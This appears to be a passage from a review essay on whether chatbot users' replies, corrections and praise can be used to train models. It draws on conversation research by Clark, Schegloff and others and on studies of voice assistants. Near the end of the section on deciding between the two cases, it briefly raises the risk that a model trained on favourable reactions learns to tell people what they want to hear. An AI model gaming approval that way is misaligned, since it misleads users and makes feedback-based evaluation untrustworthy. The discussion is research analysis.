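Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect reactions to become more common as chatbots improve, and they cite an older count as support. Petrak and colleagues found only 11 cases of feedback in 100 chats between paid online workers and the chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019. The LMSYS sample has 92 cases in 223 chats, or 41 per 100, excluding praise, which the older count did not include. Users of the old chatbot often had reason to complain, since it made a mistake in nearly half of the 100 chats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of a chatbot and talk to it more naturally.

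The explanation is plausible. The 2019 chatbot picked each reply from a fixed list of about 128,000 sentences that people had written, and it considered only its own last message and the user's answer, so correcting it was unlikely to improve its replies. A user who corrects a newer chatbot often gets a better answer straight away, which is a good reason to make corrections.

But the figure of 11 is much too low, because Petrak and colleagues drew the 100 chats only from those in which a search for complaints had found none. They had first filtered the whole collection for chats with sentences that resembled known complaints, such as "That doesn't answer my question." About 27 percent of the chats matched, and the 100 chats, which they call random, came from the other 73 percent.

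Petrak and colleagues also labelled 100 of the chats that did match and found 88 cases. Weighting the two samples by their share of the collection gives about 31 cases per 100 chats. The true figure may be a few points lower, because the matching sample included unusually many chats that closely resembled known complaints. But Hancock and colleagues had excluded replies that their program classed as dissatisfied, so the collection probably understates how often people complained. Either way, the weighting removes most of the difference between 11 and 41.

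The remaining difference could easily come from the kind of conversation. The workers in 2019 were paid to make small talk and told to chat naturally. Many LMSYS users were asking for help with code, and someone whose program still won't run has more reason to object than someone who has just heard an odd remark about pizza. The second premise doesn't depend on this comparison, since the LMSYS count shows that users react now. But the comparison gives very little support to the forecast that they will react more and more.

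The older chats are more informative about users' silence after mistakes. In the sample without matches, users ignored 35 of the chatbot's 46 mistakes. The same weighting suggests that users ignored about half of its mistakes across the whole collection. Petrak and colleagues had a category for this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because recognising an ignored mistake requires knowing that the answer was wrong, and nobody had checked the LMSYS answers. Dropping it was sensible, but the method can therefore learn only from users who give feedback, and it can't treat the rest as satisfied.

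### Finding the reactions automatically

To search the full collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave each chat to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a description of the five categories. They asked it to copy out any feedback and name the category. A short script then removed any copied text that the user had not written.

They tested this on the chats they had labelled by hand. The model flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched one of the 101 hand-labelled cases. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was about 0.58. It gave the right category for only 38, and it never flagged a bare complaint. But it did not confuse praise with the negative categories, which matters more here because the training described below used only whether a reaction was favourable.

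Some of the model's mistakes are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the chatbot worked, got a short description of machine learning, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human labeller considered it a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find the model's label understandable and suspect that many of its false alarms still contain something useful. That may be so, but a follow-up question asked out of curiosity is a poor reason to rate the previous answer lower.

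The categories were essential. When the model was asked, without them, for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, and none matched a hand-labelled case. It often picked out the user's opening request, written before there was an answer to be satisfied with. Its confidence ratings didn't help either, because more than 96 percent of them were five out of five.

A program can achieve a precision higher than 0.43. Hancock and colleagues trained a small program on 1,000 examples in which online workers had rated each of their chatbot's replies. From the worker's next message, the program identified 84 percent of the cases in which the worker was dissatisfied, and 84 percent of the cases it flagged were correct. With 40,000 examples, its precision rose to 96 percent. Their task was easier, since the chats were all small talk and they had removed replies rated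 two out of five, a middling score. Still, the result suggests that users' reactions can be detected, and that the 2024 method was a rough first attempt.

Of the million LMSYS chats, 334,319 went beyond one exchange. The search flagged 173,859 passages as reactions in 115,312 of them. If it was as precise as in the test, a human reader would also have marked about 75,000 of these passages. Negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to one, compared with about ten to one in the hand count. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find the imbalance surprising, because a user who corrects the chatbot may get a better answer, while one who thanks it gets nothing more.

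### What training on the reactions achieved

For their main experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only the praise. They took 8,448 answers that users had apparently liked and trained three models to produce similar ones. The models were small even for 2024, with 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each trained model and its original version then answered questions from a separate collection.

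One human judge compared 100 pairs of answers for each model, without knowing which was which. The judge preferred the trained version in 69 percent of comparisons for the smallest model, 81.5 percent for the middle one and 77 percent for the largest. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65, 74 and 78 percent. Two reward models agreed about the largest model but not about the smallest, where one preferred the trained version only 31 percent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think those reward models had learned from stronger models' answers and could not judge answers this weak.

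These gains look large partly because the untrained models had learned only to continue text. Almost any set of examples of a chatbot answering people will improve such a model. To find out how much the praise contributed, the researchers also trained the largest model on the same number of LMSYS chats picked at random. The table shows how often each version beat the untrained model.

| Judge | Random chats | Praised answers | Praised answers, then complaints |
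|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model (Eurus) | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| Second reward model (FsfairX) | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

A model no better than the untrained one would beat it half the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, training on random chats raised the win rate to 75 percent, and training on praised answers raised it to 78. So 25 of the 28 points came from training on chats of any kind, and at most three from choosing praised answers. By the reward models' scores, that choice accounted for somewhat more of the gain, six points out of 20 and four out of 22, but most still came from training on chats at all.

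Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude from this control that their extracted data helps. All three judges put praised answers ahead, but the paper reports no test of whether the difference could be due to chance, and the human judge never saw the answers of the model trained on random chats. Nor did anyone compare the two trained models directly, which would have been the most sensitive test. On the other hand, if the search often mistook other remarks for thanks, some of the 8,448 answers received no thanks, and a cleaner set might have done better.

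Two earlier experiments fit the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 39,000 chats with open models, selected by users' votes, and another on 45,000 chats with stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, the original model scored 3.95, the copy trained on the chats selected by vote scored 5.86, and the copy trained on the stronger models' chats scored 6.03. The last copy had more text to learn from, which may account for its small lead, but the votes did not make up for the open models' weaker answers.

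Hancock and colleagues trained their chatbot on its own replies when users seemed satisfied with them, which is closer to what a developer might hope to do. The chatbot got worse at picking the reply that a person had really given from a list of 20, and its score fell from 30.3 to 22.7 percent. When they trained it on all its replies, whether or not users seemed satisfied, the score fell further, to 19.3 percent. Users' satisfaction helped identify the better replies, but even those were worse than the human conversations the chatbot had already learned from. The models in the 2024 experiment avoided this problem because they were learning from other chatbots, many of which could already hold a conversation.

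Don-Yehiya and colleagues also made a first attempt to use the complaints. They took the 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from praised answers and trained it further with a form of preference training that uses single answers marked good or bad, rather than pairs of answers to the same question. This added between one and four points (last column of the table). They did not run a comparison with randomly chosen answers marked as bad, so the improvement could come from the complaints or just from further training.

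This attempt used only a small part of what users had written. It included corrections and bare complaints, which the researchers considered the strongest negative signals, but left out rephrasings and requests for clarification, which made up 61 of the 101 cases in the hand count. It also used only whether a reaction was positive or negative, so "No, I wanted it runny" and "That's wrong" counted equally against the answer "ten minutes", and the training left out the fact that the user had wanted a runny egg.

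## The case that listener feedback steers a conversation and does not grade it

A user who replies "No, I wanted it runny" is asking for another answer, and usually gets one straight away. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted such replies against the previous answer. The same feedback can steer a conversation, when the speaker uses it to decide what to say next, or grade it, when somebody treats the feedback as a verdict on a finished piece of talk and compares it with verdicts on other pieces.

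An opponent of training on users' reactions can argue that listener feedback serves almost entirely to steer the conversation. When Ben nodded at "go down the hill", Ana went on to the part about the church, and within a few seconds the nod had no further use. Ben's nods would show when he was ready for the next direction, but not which of Ana's directions were good.

### Talk as a joint action

The argument rests on the theory in Clark's *Using language* (1996) that talking is a joint action, which people can perform only by coordinating with each other. Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers would not be waltzing if they did their usual steps in separate rooms. A pianist playing one part of a Mozart duet might sound the same alone, but in the duet every decision about speed and loudness depends on what the other player is doing.

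Clark contrasts joint action with the view that a speaker encodes an idea and a listener decodes it. If talk worked that way, the message would be complete when it arrived, and the listener could sensibly grade it. In a joint action, the listener helps make the message. Ana's directions were clearer because Ben asked about the bank, so grading them would partly mean grading his question. Clark wrote long before today's chatbots and was not discussing how to train them, so this argument extends his account.

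Even "okay" often doesn't express approval. Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, studied people working through tasks with clear stages, such as building a Lego model. They argue that people use "uh-huh", "m-hm" and "yeah" to carry on within a stage, and "okay" and "all right" to enter or leave one. In their invented example, Ed asks John to help him move two benches, then says, "Okay, let's move this bench first," and John replies, "Okay," without either of them praising anything.

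But one of Bangerter and Clark's real examples shows that steering can involve some judgment. In a telephone call about American football, a man says he likes Reggie Roby. The other asks who Roby plays for and is told "Miami". He says "Okay", and the first man moves on to another player. Bangerter and Clark take this "okay" to mean that the questioner was satisfied with the answer. He was satisfied enough to return to the main subject, which is all that grounding requires. He would also have said "Okay" to a wrong answer if he hadn't known it was wrong.

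### During the answer or after it

Much of a frown's meaning comes from its timing. Ben frowned straight after "the big grey building", so Ana knew which words had caused the trouble. People in conversation can speak and listen at the same time. Clark points out that most written settings don't allow this, which rules out responses like "uh huh". Losing that ability may also affect understanding. *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback* (Fox Tree and Clark, 2013) associates being able to respond while somebody is talking with a better understanding of what they say.

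A chatbot normally finishes its answer before the user replies. If the answer is six paragraphs long and the user writes "that's wrong", anyone reading the record has to guess which paragraph the user meant.

This is a good reason not to treat a user's reply as a kind of nod, but it doesn't rule out treating the reply as a grade. It may even support doing so, because a user who has read a whole answer can judge it better than a listener halfway through a sentence. People also correct each other after complete answers, as the person asking about house prices did.

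### A speaker that uses the feedback

Ben nodded to somebody who would act on the nod. A chatbot can act on a correction within the same chat, but if a developer later trains a model on that chat, the person who wrote the correction may never notice the effect. This matters if people give less feedback to a speaker who ignores it.

In *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*, Buschmeier and Kopp (2018) tested this with an animated figure that reads out calendar appointments. Its program estimates five things about the listener: contact, perception, understanding, acceptance and agreement. These are close to the four levels of Allwood and colleagues, with attitude divided into acceptance and agreement. For each, the program stores the probabilities that the listener's level is low, medium or high. Buschmeier and Kopp assume that listeners know how well they are following,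 so the probabilities represent only the speaker's uncertainty.

The program revises these probabilities after each roughly phrase-length segment of speech. It considers what kind of feedback the listener gave, whether it was favourable, whether it came by voice or head movement, where the listener was looking, and how difficult the segment was. The estimates also affect one another, since somebody who has understood a phrase must have heard it. Each revision starts from the previous probabilities, so one puzzled look after a run of nods lowers the estimate without cancelling the earlier evidence.

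If the listener's understanding seems to have dropped, the agent can repeat the last segment or add redundant information to the next one. At the end of each item, the agent goes on, repeats the item or, if the estimate is unclear, asks the listener which to do. When the estimate hasn't changed for a while and is lower than it should be, the agent invites feedback by pausing, looking at the listener or saying "okay?" All these actions steer the current conversation. The estimate is about one listener, and the design includes no step for using it to improve how the agent talks to the next listener.

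A person watched each participant and entered the feedback signals as they happened, because the agent could not recognise them by itself. The experiment therefore tested only how the agent used the feedback.

Thirty-six people took part, twelve with each of three versions of the agent. One was the attentive version, another ignored feedback but asked after every item whether to go on or repeat it, and the third ignored feedback and went on without asking. The researchers told all the participants that the agent might take their feedback into account and that they would have to recall the appointments afterwards.

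Participants gave an average of 1.97 feedback signals per presentation to the attentive agent and 0.65 to the agent that simply went on. Every participant with the attentive agent gave at least 1.65 per presentation, more than anyone gave the agent that always asked (at most 0.92, not counting answers to its questions). The signals were mostly nods, "okay" and "mhm", and resembled those that people give each other.

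Buschmeier and Kopp conclude that people stopped giving feedback when they sensed it had no effect. But the attentive agent also invited feedback, and 54 percent of the signals it received followed an invitation. Without those, it received 0.91 signals per presentation, so the invitations could account for as much as four fifths of its lead over the agent that went on regardless of feedback, though some people would presumably have nodded without an invitation. Buschmeier and Kopp argue that the invitations can't explain the whole lead. The averages support this, but Buschmeier and Kopp did not test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. Human speakers also invite nods, by glancing at the listener, so an agent that never did so would be a strange model of an attentive speaker.

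Participants were more inclined to say that the attentive agent wanted them to understand and helped them when they had difficulty. *Efficient communication through attentive speaking*, an abstract with further results from the experiment, reports that people recalled the appointments best with the agent that always asked, which also took the longest, and worst with the agent that ignored listeners, which was the fastest. The attentive agent came between them on both recall and time. For the time spent, it achieved 1.18 times as much recall as the agent that always asked, but only 0.55 times as much as the one that ignored listeners.

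If users correct a chatbot more when it responds well to corrections, developers who count complaints have a poor measure of how bad its answers were. A chatbot that keeps repeating its mistakes might get fewer complaints than a better one because its users have given up.

### An avatar that nods on a timer

*TANDE* (Gedeus, Good and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles, with people talking and an avatar listening. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 each had three sessions in which they talked to the avatar about stressful experiences. In one session, the avatar spoke and looked at them but otherwise kept still. In another it nodded and gestured as it talked, and in a third it also said "mhm".

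While the person was talking, a timer triggered this feedback about every seven seconds, regardless of what the person said. The researchers based the rate on recordings of young adults in conversation and varied the gaps so that the avatar wouldn't seem mechanical.

People's ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the sessions, though the still avatar scored slightly higher for rapport and engagement. Fourteen people preferred the avatar that only nodded, twelve preferred the still one, and eight preferred the one that also said "mhm". Two noticed no difference. In their comments, 25 people were positive about the nodding, but 15 had mixed or negative views of the "mhm". One said "it felt like I was constantly getting cut off".

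This is roughly what the steering account predicts. A nod that would have come whatever the speaker said can't help the speaker decide what to say next, so there is little reason to value it. But the result has other possible explanations. In all three sessions, a language model wrote the avatar's replies, using the conversation and a program's reading of the person's face. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that these replies may have mattered so much that nods added little. Badly timed feedback may also have cancelled out any benefit. Oertel and colleagues review earlier studies which found that artificial listeners could improve rapport with appropriate feedback and do harm with inappropriate feedback. The experiment also had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a small effect.

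A fourth session, with nods that depended on what the person was saying, would have helped to separate these explanations. Audio recordings would also have helped, since the effects in the experiments on distracted listeners and frowning avatars appeared in the speakers' stories and answers. Gedeus and colleagues made no recordings, to protect people's privacy, so they had only the ratings and comments.

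### One listener's needs

A description that works for one listener may fail for another. *What is Functional Communication?* (Doedens and Meteyard, 2022), a review that applies Clark's framework to people with language problems after brain damage, gives the example of "small candle". The phrase may be clear because the other candles in the room are bigger, because the speaker and listener have just been talking about that candle, or because they both remember it from an earlier occasion. A listener's "yeah" shows that the phrase was clear to that listener, but not that it would be clear in a candle shop.

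Someone who wants a runny egg may complain if a chatbot says to boil it for ten minutes, but that answer is reasonable for someone who wants a hard-boiled egg. If a developer counts the complaint against the answer, the model may become less likely to give it to either person.

But the objection applies to only some reactions. "This code won't run" usually points to a fault that would affect anyone with the same setup. A model is also trained on the conversation before the answer, so it can learn to give short answers to users who ask for them. The objection is stronger when users did not mention a need beforehand, as with the runny egg. Such a complaint may be a better reason for the model to ask how the user likes their eggs than to avoid saying "ten minutes".

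### Who repairs a misunderstanding

Clark and Krych argue that two people talking choose ways of communicating that take the least combined effort. A vague phrase can therefore be a sensible choice if the listener can easily ask about it. Ana could have described the library's windows, roof and front steps, but "the big grey building" was quicker, and Ben's question took only a moment. Someone grading her directions from a transcript would probably mark that phrase down, although it caused the pair very little extra work.

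With a chatbot, the user may have to do most of this work. If the chatbot guesses wrong about what an unclear question means, the user has to rephrase it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted such rephrasing against the answer, but the fault may lie in the original question. Sometimes the answer still deserves the bad mark, because the chatbot could have asked what the user meant.

### Feedback meant for somebody else

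Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained their models on reactions to other chatbots' answers. Clark's distinction between participants and overhearers suggests why this could be a problem. In his example, Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog, while Damon listens from nearby. Alan designs the question for Barbara and can rely on what they both know. If he doesn't want Damon to understand, he can ask whether she has seen "you-know-what". Damon would then learn little from Barbara's "no", though Alan would understand it.

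A model learning from another chatbot's chats is in some ways like Damon. When a user writes "Much better, thanks", they may mean only that the answer was better than a terrible earlier one, which contained mistakes the new model never makes. The overhearers in Schober and Clark's matching game are evidence that people understand a conversation less well when they can't take part in it.

This argument by analogy has two weak points. The overhearers were trying to understand descriptions, whereas the model is learning to produce answers. A model in training can also be given the whole written chat, including the terrible first answer, so it resembles the overhearers who listened from the start, and they did better than the latecomers. A researcher could test how much the difference between taking part and overhearing matters by training one copy of a model on reactions to its own answers and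 another on reactions to a different chatbot's, keeping the questions and the amount of data the same.

### What people carry into later conversations

Defenders of learning from users can reply that steering and learning often happen together. In the matching game, feedback that steered the speaker in the first round also gave the pair names to use in later rounds. Mills and Redeker (2023) call this quick agreement on wording a central finding of research on dialogue. Clark uses the term common ground for the knowledge and beliefs that two people think they share. It includes their past conversations and grows as they spend time together. So a listener's brief response may still affect how the speaker talks to that person a month later.

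The purpose of a signal also doesn't limit what others can learn from it. In *Discourse as interactional achievement*, Schegloff observes that an audience's wrinkled brows and nods affect whether a lecturer simplifies a point or moves on to a subtler one. Suppose the lecturer sees wrinkled brows at the same diagram every year and redraws it. The students were only trying to follow that day's lecture, but their confusion was still good evidence that the diagram was unclear.

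The reply shows that a speaker can learn from steering signals. It gives less support for training one model on everybody's reactions, because the names from the matching game mainly help the pair who agreed on them. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot would be a memory of one user's preferences, not a change to the model everyone uses.

Writers are a better example of general learning. Clark and Krych mention that reporters and novelists make themselves understood without immediate feedback, apparently because training and experience have taught them to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. A developer wants a chatbot to have much the same skill. But Clark and Krych don't suggest that writers learned this skill from listeners' nods, and an editor's comments on a finished draft are closer to grading than to steering.

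### Facts that could decide between the two cases

The lecturer redrew the diagram after many students, in different years, wrinkled their brows at the same thing, and this kind of agreement is the evidence that matters most. If many chatbot users would object to the same answer for the same reason, their reactions are evidence about the answer, whatever they wrote them to achieve. Reactions that depend mainly on who is asking are useful for steering that chat, and perhaps for remembering that user, but they are poor grades of the answer.

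How useful chatbot users' reactions are for training also depends on how much typed replies preserve of what people express with nods and frowns, and on whether a program can tell which part of an answer a reply refers to. Even an accurate complaint is of little use for training if the model could have found the mistake by checking its own work. Praise is worth learning from only if users are more likely to give it to good answers, including when they can't check the facts themselves. A model that learns to get favourable reactions might do so by giving better answers or by telling people what they want to hear.

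## Which signals remain when the listener types

If Ben had asked a chatbot the way to the station, it would have received only the words he typed and sent, not his nod, frown or wince. The chat record also would not show which words he was reading when he frowned.

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect which ways of grounding are possible in it and how much effort each takes. These properties can be used to predict what a medium like this removes. Their 1991 paper covers telephones, letters and email, among other media, but not chatbots, so the last column of the table applies their definitions to a text chatbot.

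| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Text chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same place | Yes | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives at about the time the sender produces it | Yes | Partly |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes |
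| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | No | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before sending it | No | Yes |

Cotemporality is only partial because a chatbot usually displays its answer as it produces it, while the user's message arrives all at once. Typed messages don't have to arrive this way. Clark and Brennan describe a program called *talk* that showed two people's letters as they typed them, in separate halves of the screen, so both could write at the same time. A chatbot could also receive half-typed messages, but most wait for the user to press enter.

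Clark and Brennan use the word "okay" to show how a signal can be harder to use in one medium than in another. On the telephone, a listener can time it so precisely that it shows understanding without interrupting. On a keyboard, it takes more effort to produce and is hard to time, so it may interrupt the other typist. With a chatbot, it also serves little purpose, because Schegloff's continuers let a speaker carry on, and a chatbot carries on to the end of its answer anyway. An "okay" sent afterwards will usually produce another answer, which the user has to read or ignore.

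Typing also hides hesitation. In Clark and Krych's building task, a director gave more information whenever a builder delayed the next step. A chatbot user who pauses over a confusing answer sends no such signal. A developer could record how long the user took to reply, but the user may have been doing something else during that time.

The signals that remain are mostly those that users think are worth typing, such as corrections. Typing removes the signals that a satisfied listener gives with the least effort, such as nods and "mm-hm", which is probably part of the reason praise is scarce in chat logs.

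The remaining signals can be more exact than a frown. The answer stays on the screen, so a user can copy the faulty line and reword the complaint until it matches what they mean. But the signals can be harder to separate. Clark and Brennan note that people try to do more within a turn when changing speakers takes more effort. A chatbot user might write, "Great, that works, but make it shorter and do the same for March," which contains praise, a complaint and a new request.

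### Repairs in typed conversations

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted the things that people and chatbots do to reach an understanding. They took 55,344 English conversations from WildChat, one per user, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection in which one person plays the part of an automated assistant. They sorted what each side did into three groups of "grounding acts":

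- Addressing a problem: repairing a misunderstanding, putting the same request in other words, or starting a new session with it.
- Dealing with uncertainty: asking what the other meant, or giving more than they asked for, which the paper calls an overresponse.
- Moving forward: acknowledging what the other said, asking a follow-up question, or making some other relevant next move.

The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. Three of the researchers checked its work by labelling 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. After they discussed their differences and relabelled the messages, their agreement averaged 0.71, where 0 is chance. The model scored 0.75 out of 1 against their final labels, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Only four of the 108 messages were acknowledgements, too few to show how well the model recognises them. Some of the four may have come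 from chatbots rather than users, since Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots overproduce acknowledgements, for example by repeating the request before answering it.

Users repaired a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with chatbots and reworded a request in another 5 percent. When people played the assistant, the figures were 3 and 4 percent. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7 percent of sessions opened with the user repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

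The paper also reports that restarts were more common than repairs within a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the 18 percent figure, unless WildChat's repair rate was well below the average for the two services or the paper's figures for repairing and rewording are swapped. Either way, about 23 percent of users' turns with chatbots addressed a problem, compared with 7 percent of their turns with human assistants.

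People typed the MultiWOZ conversations too, so this difference does not show how typing affects feedback. It also does not show that chatbots misunderstand people three times as often as human assistants do, because the users had different kinds of tasks. WildChat and Bing Chat users brought their own problems, including code, medical worries and half-finished essays, whereas MultiWOZ users were paid workers acting out set tasks such as booking a hotel. Someone who starts with a clear written goal has less to clarify. Shaikh and colleagues say that such differences make direct comparisons difficult.

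According to the paper's summary, chatbots were also three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. That figure compares chatbots, which asked in 2 percent of their turns, with their users, who asked in 6 percent. Human assistants also asked in 2 percent of their turns. But chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. This resembles the extra words that Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers used when they could hear no feedback, but it may have a simpler cause, because critics of reward models say that these models favour long answers.

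Problems tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a turn addressed a problem was 0.12 for first turns and 0.30 for turns right after one that addressed a problem. In Bing Chat, the chances were 0.08 and 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, which may well happen sometimes, since a chatbot that has misread a request works from its own mistaken answer in the next turn. But a difficult or badly worded request would produce the same pattern without one failure causing the next. Either way, ten complaints from two chats are weaker evidence about a model than ten from ten chats, so developers should be careful when counting complaints.

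Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict what a user would do next from the user's messages, without seeing the answer to the latest one. On opening messages, it could distinguish a request that would lead to a given kind of reaction from one that would not about 61 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it suggests that a user's reaction depends partly on the request, whatever the chatbot answers. For example, someone who writes only "write me a resume" will probably have to add something, however good the first attempt is.

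The researchers used this model's most confident predictions to build a test of whether chatbots ask questions when they should. Seven models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked questions in about 2 percent of the cases that called for them. A chatbot that rarely asks questions also gives its users few chances to give quick responses. It could invite feedback, as Buschmeier and Kopp's attentive agent did, by asking "Do you mean the library?", which a user can answer in one word.

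### Acknowledgements in speech and writing

Written dialogue leaves out some of the feedback found in speech. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (Pilán, Prévot and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary conversations in eight languages with film and television subtitles. Words that often signal feedback, such as "yeah", "uh-huh" and "really", appeared in 40 to 50 percent of utterances in the conversations, but in only 10 to 20 percent of those in the subtitles.

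Subtitles are an extreme case. Scriptwriters have little use for an "uh-huh" that doesn't advance the story, subtitlers have to save space, and the audience can see the actor nod. STAC, an English collection of typed group chats in which people negotiate, is closer to a chatbot's situation. Pilán and colleagues used a program trained on telephone calls, which classed 8.8 percent of the STAC messages as feedback, compared with 20 to 31 percent in the three spoken English collections they ran it on.

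Feedback was less than half as common in typed conversation as in speech, even when the reader was a person. However, the typed conversations came from one collection of one kind of chat, and a program trained on telephone calls may miss typed forms of feedback. Pilán and colleagues mention that STAC contains emojis, which can partly replace a smile or a nod.

The balance of favourable and unfavourable feedback also differs. In the spoken conversations, most feedback was positive or simply encouraged the speaker to go on. Subtitles contained a larger share of negative feedback, probably because disagreement makes a better story. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that negative reactions far outnumbered praise in chats with chatbots. People also object sometimes when they talk to each other, but their objections look rare among so many "yeah"s. The chatbot finding therefore doesn't show that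 users dislike most answers.

Acknowledgements are hard to interpret even for experts working from a transcript. Pilán and colleagues asked annotators to decide whether each utterance showed agreement, showed only that the listener had heard, or signalled a problem. Consistency between two annotators, on the same kind of scale as before, was 0.59 for agreement, 0.54 for problems and only 0.42 for acknowledgements. Unclear breaks between speakers in the subtitles made the task harder. A chatbot's records show who wrote what, but a typed "ok" still lacks the tone of voice that might distinguish "I see" from "I agree".

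### How much one backchannel says

How much information a developer loses without backchannels depends on how much each one carries. Qian and Skantze (2026), in *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how closely a backchannel fits what comes before it. They played 100 American English speakers extracts from telephone calls, each a single turn lasting 4 to 80 seconds, and showed them the transcripts. After each extract, the participants heard three recorded backchannels, such as "right", "wow" and "mhm". One was the listener's real response, and the other two came from different people in different calls.

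People rated how well each backchannel fitted, from 1 to 5. The backchannel with the highest average rating was the real response in 47.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. A model that Qian and Skantze had trained on telephone calls picked the real response 72.3 percent of the time when it could use the five previous turns of the call. With only one previous turn, which is all that people heard, it picked the real response 62.0 percent of the time.

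The model probably gained little from matching the sound of the line, which it could have done because the real backchannel came from the same call as the extract. The raters had instructions to ignore that sound. On a related test, where chance was 10 percent, the best version of the model scored 49.8 percent, and it still scored 44.2 percent when it received the earlier conversation only as text.

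Qian and Skantze suggest that people did badly because several backchannels may suit the same remark. If "right", "yeah" and "mhm" would all have been suitable, we can learn little about the remark from the listener's choice of "right". The model's results show that the choice isn't arbitrary and that it is easier to explain given more of the conversation. They don't show how well the listener understood the remark or what they thought of it.

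The same people also rated how positive, energetic and surprised each backchannel sounded. "Absolutely" averaged 4.0 out of 5 for positivity, but "mhm" averaged 2.9, close to the middle of the scale. "Wow" scored 3.9 for surprise and "mhm" scored 2.0. Ratings for some words, especially "oh", varied a good deal with delivery. An "mhm" would therefore work poorly as a grade even if a chatbot could hear it. Its absence from typed chat matters more for steering, because a speaker can use the presence and timing of an "mhm".

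### Assistants that listen while they speak

Some voice assistants can now hear these signals. As *PACE* (2026) explains, a half-duplex assistant alternates between listening and speaking, so it works much like a text chatbot read aloud. A full-duplex assistant keeps the microphone on while it talks, so it can hear the user say "mm-hm", hesitate or interrupt at any point. In Clark and Brennan's terms, it restores audibility and simultaneity.

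A spoken assistant first has to avoid treating "mm-hm" as an interruption. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), a simple detector that reacts to any voice will cut the assistant off mid-clause whenever the user murmurs. Better systems classify what the user is doing. In a worked example from *DuplexSLA* (2026), the user says the Chinese for "that's right" during a long answer, and the model labels this as a backchannel and continues its planned answer. One benchmark, described in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026), defines success the same way: the model should treat a user's backchannel as feedback, not as a new turn, and carry on.

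This is how a speaker should respond to a continuer, but human speakers also change what they say. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice models do so. This part of the benchmark covered ten models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. While a model was talking, a simulated user played it a short recorded remark. The right response was sometimes to carry on as before and sometimes to carry on with a shorter or simpler answer.

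On average, the models kept talking in 85 to 91 percent of cases, whichever response was right. Another language model judged what they said next in those cases. When they only had to continue, they succeeded 73.3 percent of the time. When they should have shortened the answer, they did so 4.5 percent of the time, and when they should have simplified it, 5.7 percent. Most of the time, these models used the remark to decide whether to stop but not what to say.

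Much of the other work on backchannels concerns those an assistant produces. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component that predicts when a voice model should say something like "uh-huh" to the user. People rated the results about as highly as real backchannels. Such a component makes the assistant a better listener, but does not help it use the signals users give while listening to it.

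There is less evidence about assistants that can see. At least two of the models in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 4.5, can process images as well as speech, but the benchmark used only sound. Gedeus and colleagues' avatar took the person's face into account, but only to steer its next reply.

There is also no published evidence that developers train models on live users' backchannels, though companies don't disclose everything they do with recordings. Full-duplex models learn when to speak and when to stay quiet from backchannels in recorded conversations between people, but this doesn't teach them which of their own answers worked. The preference training in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) used about 165,700 pairs of responses. A model generated the candidate responses for points in old telephone calls, and automatic scores determined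 which response in each pair was better. *DuplexGen* (2026) uses people's preferences, but the developers collect them by asking people whether an assistant should speak, wait or respond at a given moment.

A developer who wanted to train on users' spoken feedback would also have to record exactly when the loudspeaker played each word. *PACE* points out that a full-duplex assistant may have generated words that the user has not yet heard. If the developer knew which words had been played when the user said "hm?", they could locate the problem to within a few words.

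## How a user's reply is turned into a training signal

A user who was told to boil an egg for ten minutes might reply, "No, I wanted it runny." To train a model on that reply, a developer has to work out which text the model should become more likely to write and which text it should become less likely to write. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted such replies into categories, then trained only on whether each was favourable. Other methods use less of the information in a reply, or much more.

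### Asking for help

The chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built for small talk used a reply in one of two ways, depending on how satisfied the user seemed. After each user message, a program estimated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the chat went on, and the message became a new example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If it was lower, the chatbot said, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It then stored the user's suggestion and asked for a new topic. The researchers later retrained the chatbot to predict both the messages from satisfied users and the suggestions.

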